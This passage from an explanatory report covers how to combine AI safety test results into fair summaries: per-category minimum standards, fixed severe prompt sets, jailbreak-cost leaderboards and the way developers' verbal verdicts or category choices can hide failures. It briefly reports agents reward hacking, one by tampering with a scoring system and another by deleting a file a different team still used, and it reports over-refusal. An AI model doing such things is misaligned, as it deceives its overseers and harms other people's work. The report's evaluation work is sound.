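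A much smaller shift would help with models A and B. Moving 1,900 prompts from hate speech to bioweapons would reduce the standard error of B's bioweapons rate from 3.1 percentage points to 0.7. The standard error of its hate speech rate would rise only from 0.16 to 0.22 points.

The tester would then have to calculate the overall rate with the original weights. Otherwise B's failure rate would rise from 1.0% to 2.9% just because the test contained more of the prompts B fails. Good bioweapons prompts are also expensive, because experts have to write them and often have to grade the answers.

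### Fixed sets of severe or difficult prompts

A tester can choose a small set of the most dangerous prompts once and give it to every model. BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity group SecureBio, includes such a set. Experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers. The highest tier covers a few topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The middle tier covers risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the lowest covers harmless and borderline biology.

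SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) separately reports the share of hazardous prompts (the upper two tiers) that a model refuses and the share of lowest-tier prompts that it answers. In early November, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts but answered only 56.7% of the lowest-tier prompts. Grok 4.7 refused about 80% and answered about 98%. A plain average would give Grok 89 and Opus 78, although Grok failed to refuse about 20 times as many hazardous prompts.

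A fixed set also lets testers notice changes after release. Opus 5.5's score on the lowest tier had been only 37.3% a week earlier, and Grok's refusal rate had been 88.5% in early October. SecureBio attributes both changes to the filters around the models. A safety table published at launch can therefore be out of date within weeks.

The refusal score still combines two tiers, so it doesn't show whether the 1% that Opus failed to refuse came from the most dangerous topics. A separate rate for the highest tier would show this.

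Choosing test prompts by how often models fail them is riskier than choosing by severity. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 10,000 prompts, and 30 of those prompts are the same. If a tester builds the difficult set from the first model's failures, the first model fails all 100 prompts and the second fails 30. The second looks more than three times as safe because the set leaves out its other 70 failures, although both models fail 1% of all the prompts.

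Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found pairs of real models that had the same measured ability but got different results on about a fifth of prompts. Testers can reduce the problem by building the prompt set from many models' failures and adding a random sample of other prompts each time they test a new model. They should also replace prompts regularly so that developers can't train towards a known set.

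### A minimum standard in every category

With a minimum standard, the tester sets a limit for each category before the test and reports no average for a model that exceeds any limit. Good results on hate speech then can't make up for bad ones on bioweapons.

A minimum standard for every category doesn't need a Bonferroni correction to limit the chance that a dangerous model passes, unlike a search for bad categories. Suppose a model passes a category only if the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 1%. A model whose true failure rate exceeds 1% in one category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all 20.

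Good models can fail the 1% requirement by chance. By the rule of three, a model tested on 300 prompts per category meets it only if it has no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing one category, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of passing all 20. With 1,000 prompts per category, the tester can allow up to four failures in each, and the same model passes all 20 categories 93% of the time, but this takes 20,000 prompts in total.

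In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a minimum standard that specifies attacks instead of failure rates, along with a leaderboard that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models to look for universal jailbreaks. These are methods that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

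| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5, all domains | $58 |
| Grok 4.5, cyber only | $24 |

The $24 figure shows why a worst-case number suits this kind of risk. If a model cost $14,000 to break in each of two domains and $24 in a third, the average would be about $9,300, but an attacker interested in the third domain would need only $24. FAR.AI extends the argument to the whole industry, because if one model refuses a request, the attacker can try another.

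These estimates are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools, and a more skilled attacker might do much better. The definition of a universal jailbreak also excludes a method that works on only one request in a hundred, even if that request is for the most dangerous weapon on the list. The leaderboard measures how hard it is to jailbreak a model across a whole domain, so it can't replace a search for single severe failures.

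FAR.AI's standard lists the kinds of attack a model should withstand. It is based only on defences that other developers already use, so a developer that falls short can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet. But this also means the standard can't require anything in a category that every developer neglects. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, though it warns that meeting it doesn't prove a model secure.

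Agreeing on limits for failure rates will be harder. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, there is still no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Until there is one, each tester has to choose and defend its own limits.

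### An overall verdict in words

Developers often summarise category results in a phrase instead of a number, which can hide the same changes. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic calls the model's results on its standard safeguard tests "broadly comparable" to those of Claude Opus 5. In multi-turn conversations, however, the new model did better on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. On single requests, it gave harmless responses slightly less often, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

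Anthropic lists these changes immediately after the verdict but doesn't give their sizes in the summary. "Broadly comparable" could be fair if all of them were small, but it would be a poor description if a big improvement on weapons had offset a big decline on surveillance, because the improvement wouldn't help a journalist worried about being tracked.

The choice of phrase isn't consistent either. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had called Mythos 5.1's results "mixed" compared with those of Mythos 5. Like Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 had done somewhat worse on single requests and about as well in longer conversations. Someone who saw only the two phrases would probably think Opus 5.5 had held up better, but the summaries don't establish that.

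Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is more positive, reporting the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. This doesn't contradict the system card, because the audit mainly tests for misaligned behaviour in simulated situations, and a model can do well on it while declining on other tests. Even within the alignment tests, a better overall result can hide a decline in one kind of behaviour. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic reported that it scored better than Mythos 5 on alignment overall but ignored explicit constraints slightly more often.

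The results for agents show why two rates can be more useful than a single verdict. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. This combination might suit a security team but not a company that offers the model to the public.

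### One number, long tables and convenient categories

Buyers and regulators often say that they need one number. A procurement officer may have to compare 50 models, and a regulator has to approve a model or not. A minimum standard meets this need better than an average does, because it gives a yes or no answer and a good result in one category can't make up for a failure in another. Those who need a ranking can then rank the models that pass. Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard is a modest version of this. It ranks models by their average risk score and puts the over-refusal score beside it in parentheses, so readers can see when a model did well by refusing too much.

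A yes-or-no verdict can separate models that are almost identical, and it doesn't help a buyer choose among models that all fail. Publishing the category table with the verdict solves both problems.

Long tables can also hide failures, because few people will notice one bad figure among hundreds. A single figure can also be an average, like Gray Swan's reward hacking rates, which combine acts of very different severity. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tampering with the scoring system as one kind of reward hacking. In another case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that a different team was still using.

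Testers can make a table easier to read by listing the most severe categories first and marking every result that exceeds its limit. They also need to explain what the numbers mean. *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports* argues that a compact table can make a safety claim look more settled than the test method justifies, because it leaves out details such as the task design, the comparison and the remaining uncertainty. For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that would have developers disclose such details and how the results affected their decisions.

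The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can choose category boundaries that improve its results. Suppose B's developer merges bioweapons help and cyberattack help into one category called "dangerous capabilities". B has 20 failures on the 1,000 prompts in that category, a rate of 2.0%. Its worst-category rate falls from 11.0% to 2.0% even though its responses are the same. A's worst-category rate is 3.0%, so B now has the lower rate both overall and in the worst category.

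A developer can also leave a category out. In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that developers' published safety results came from a "relatively narrow and idiosyncratic set" of benchmarks. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

No set of categories is neutral, so the best protection is to take the choice away from the developer. An outside body can fix the categories before the test, as MLCommons does with its 12 hazards. The tester can also publish the result for every prompt with a short label for its subject, replacing the text with a code if the prompt is dangerous or secret. Anyone could then separate the bioweapons results from the cyberattack results again. Critics could search hundreds of groupings for one that looks bad,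 so a bad result in a new grouping needs a second test on fresh prompts.

### A one-page report for models A and B

A short report on the two invented models could use a minimum standard that limits failure rates to 1% for bioweapons help, 2% for cyberattack help and for self-harm, 4% for fraud and 5% for hate speech. A model passes a category if the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below the limit, and fails if its measured rate is above the limit. Otherwise, it needs more tests.

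On the original prompts, A passes four categories, but its clean result on 100 bioweapons prompts gives an upper bound of almost 3% on its failure rate. The tester gives A another 200 bioweapons prompts. A passes them all, which brings the bound just below 1%. B doesn't need more tests to settle its result, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would fail 11 or more of 100 prompts less than once in 100 million such tests. The tester still sends each of B's 11 failed prompts ten more times to find out whether the failures repeat.

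| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Met in all five categories | **Not met: bioweapons help** |
| Overall failure rate | 2.0% | Not given |
| Worst result relative to its limit | Hate speech: 3.0%, limit 5% | Bioweapons help: 11.0%, limit 1% |
| Repeat tests of bioweapons failures | No failures to repeat | 104 of 110 new responses failed |
| Grading | Experts for bioweapons, AI for the rest | Experts for bioweapons, AI for the rest |
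| Not tested | Privacy, child safety, use of tools | Privacy, child safety, use of tools |

The category results go underneath, with the most severe category first.

| Category | Limit | A: failures / prompts | A: rate (upper bound) | B: failures / prompts | B: rate (upper bound) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bioweapons help | 1% | 0 / 300 | 0.0% (0.99%) | 11 / 100 | 11.0% (17.55%) |
| Cyberattack help | 2% | 0 / 900 | 0.0% (0.33%) | 9 / 900 | 1.0% (1.74%) |
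| Self-harm | 2% | 20 / 2,000 | 1.0% (1.45%) | 10 / 2,000 | 0.5% (0.85%) |
| Fraud | 4% | 60 / 3,000 | 2.0% (2.47%) | 30 / 3,000 | 1.0% (1.35%) |
| Hate speech | 5% | 120 / 4,000 | 3.0% (3.48%) | 40 / 4,000 | 1.0% (1.30%) |

A's overall rate uses the original weights, so the 200 extra prompts don't improve it. Readers can work out B's overall rate from the table, but B's developer can't quote it as the headline result. The developer can also use the repeat tests to see which failures to work on first, because the same few prompts get through nearly every time.

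The charity that runs a chat service for teenagers might still prefer B for its self-harm results, but it would now know to ask whether B's developer can block bioweapons requests before they reach the model.
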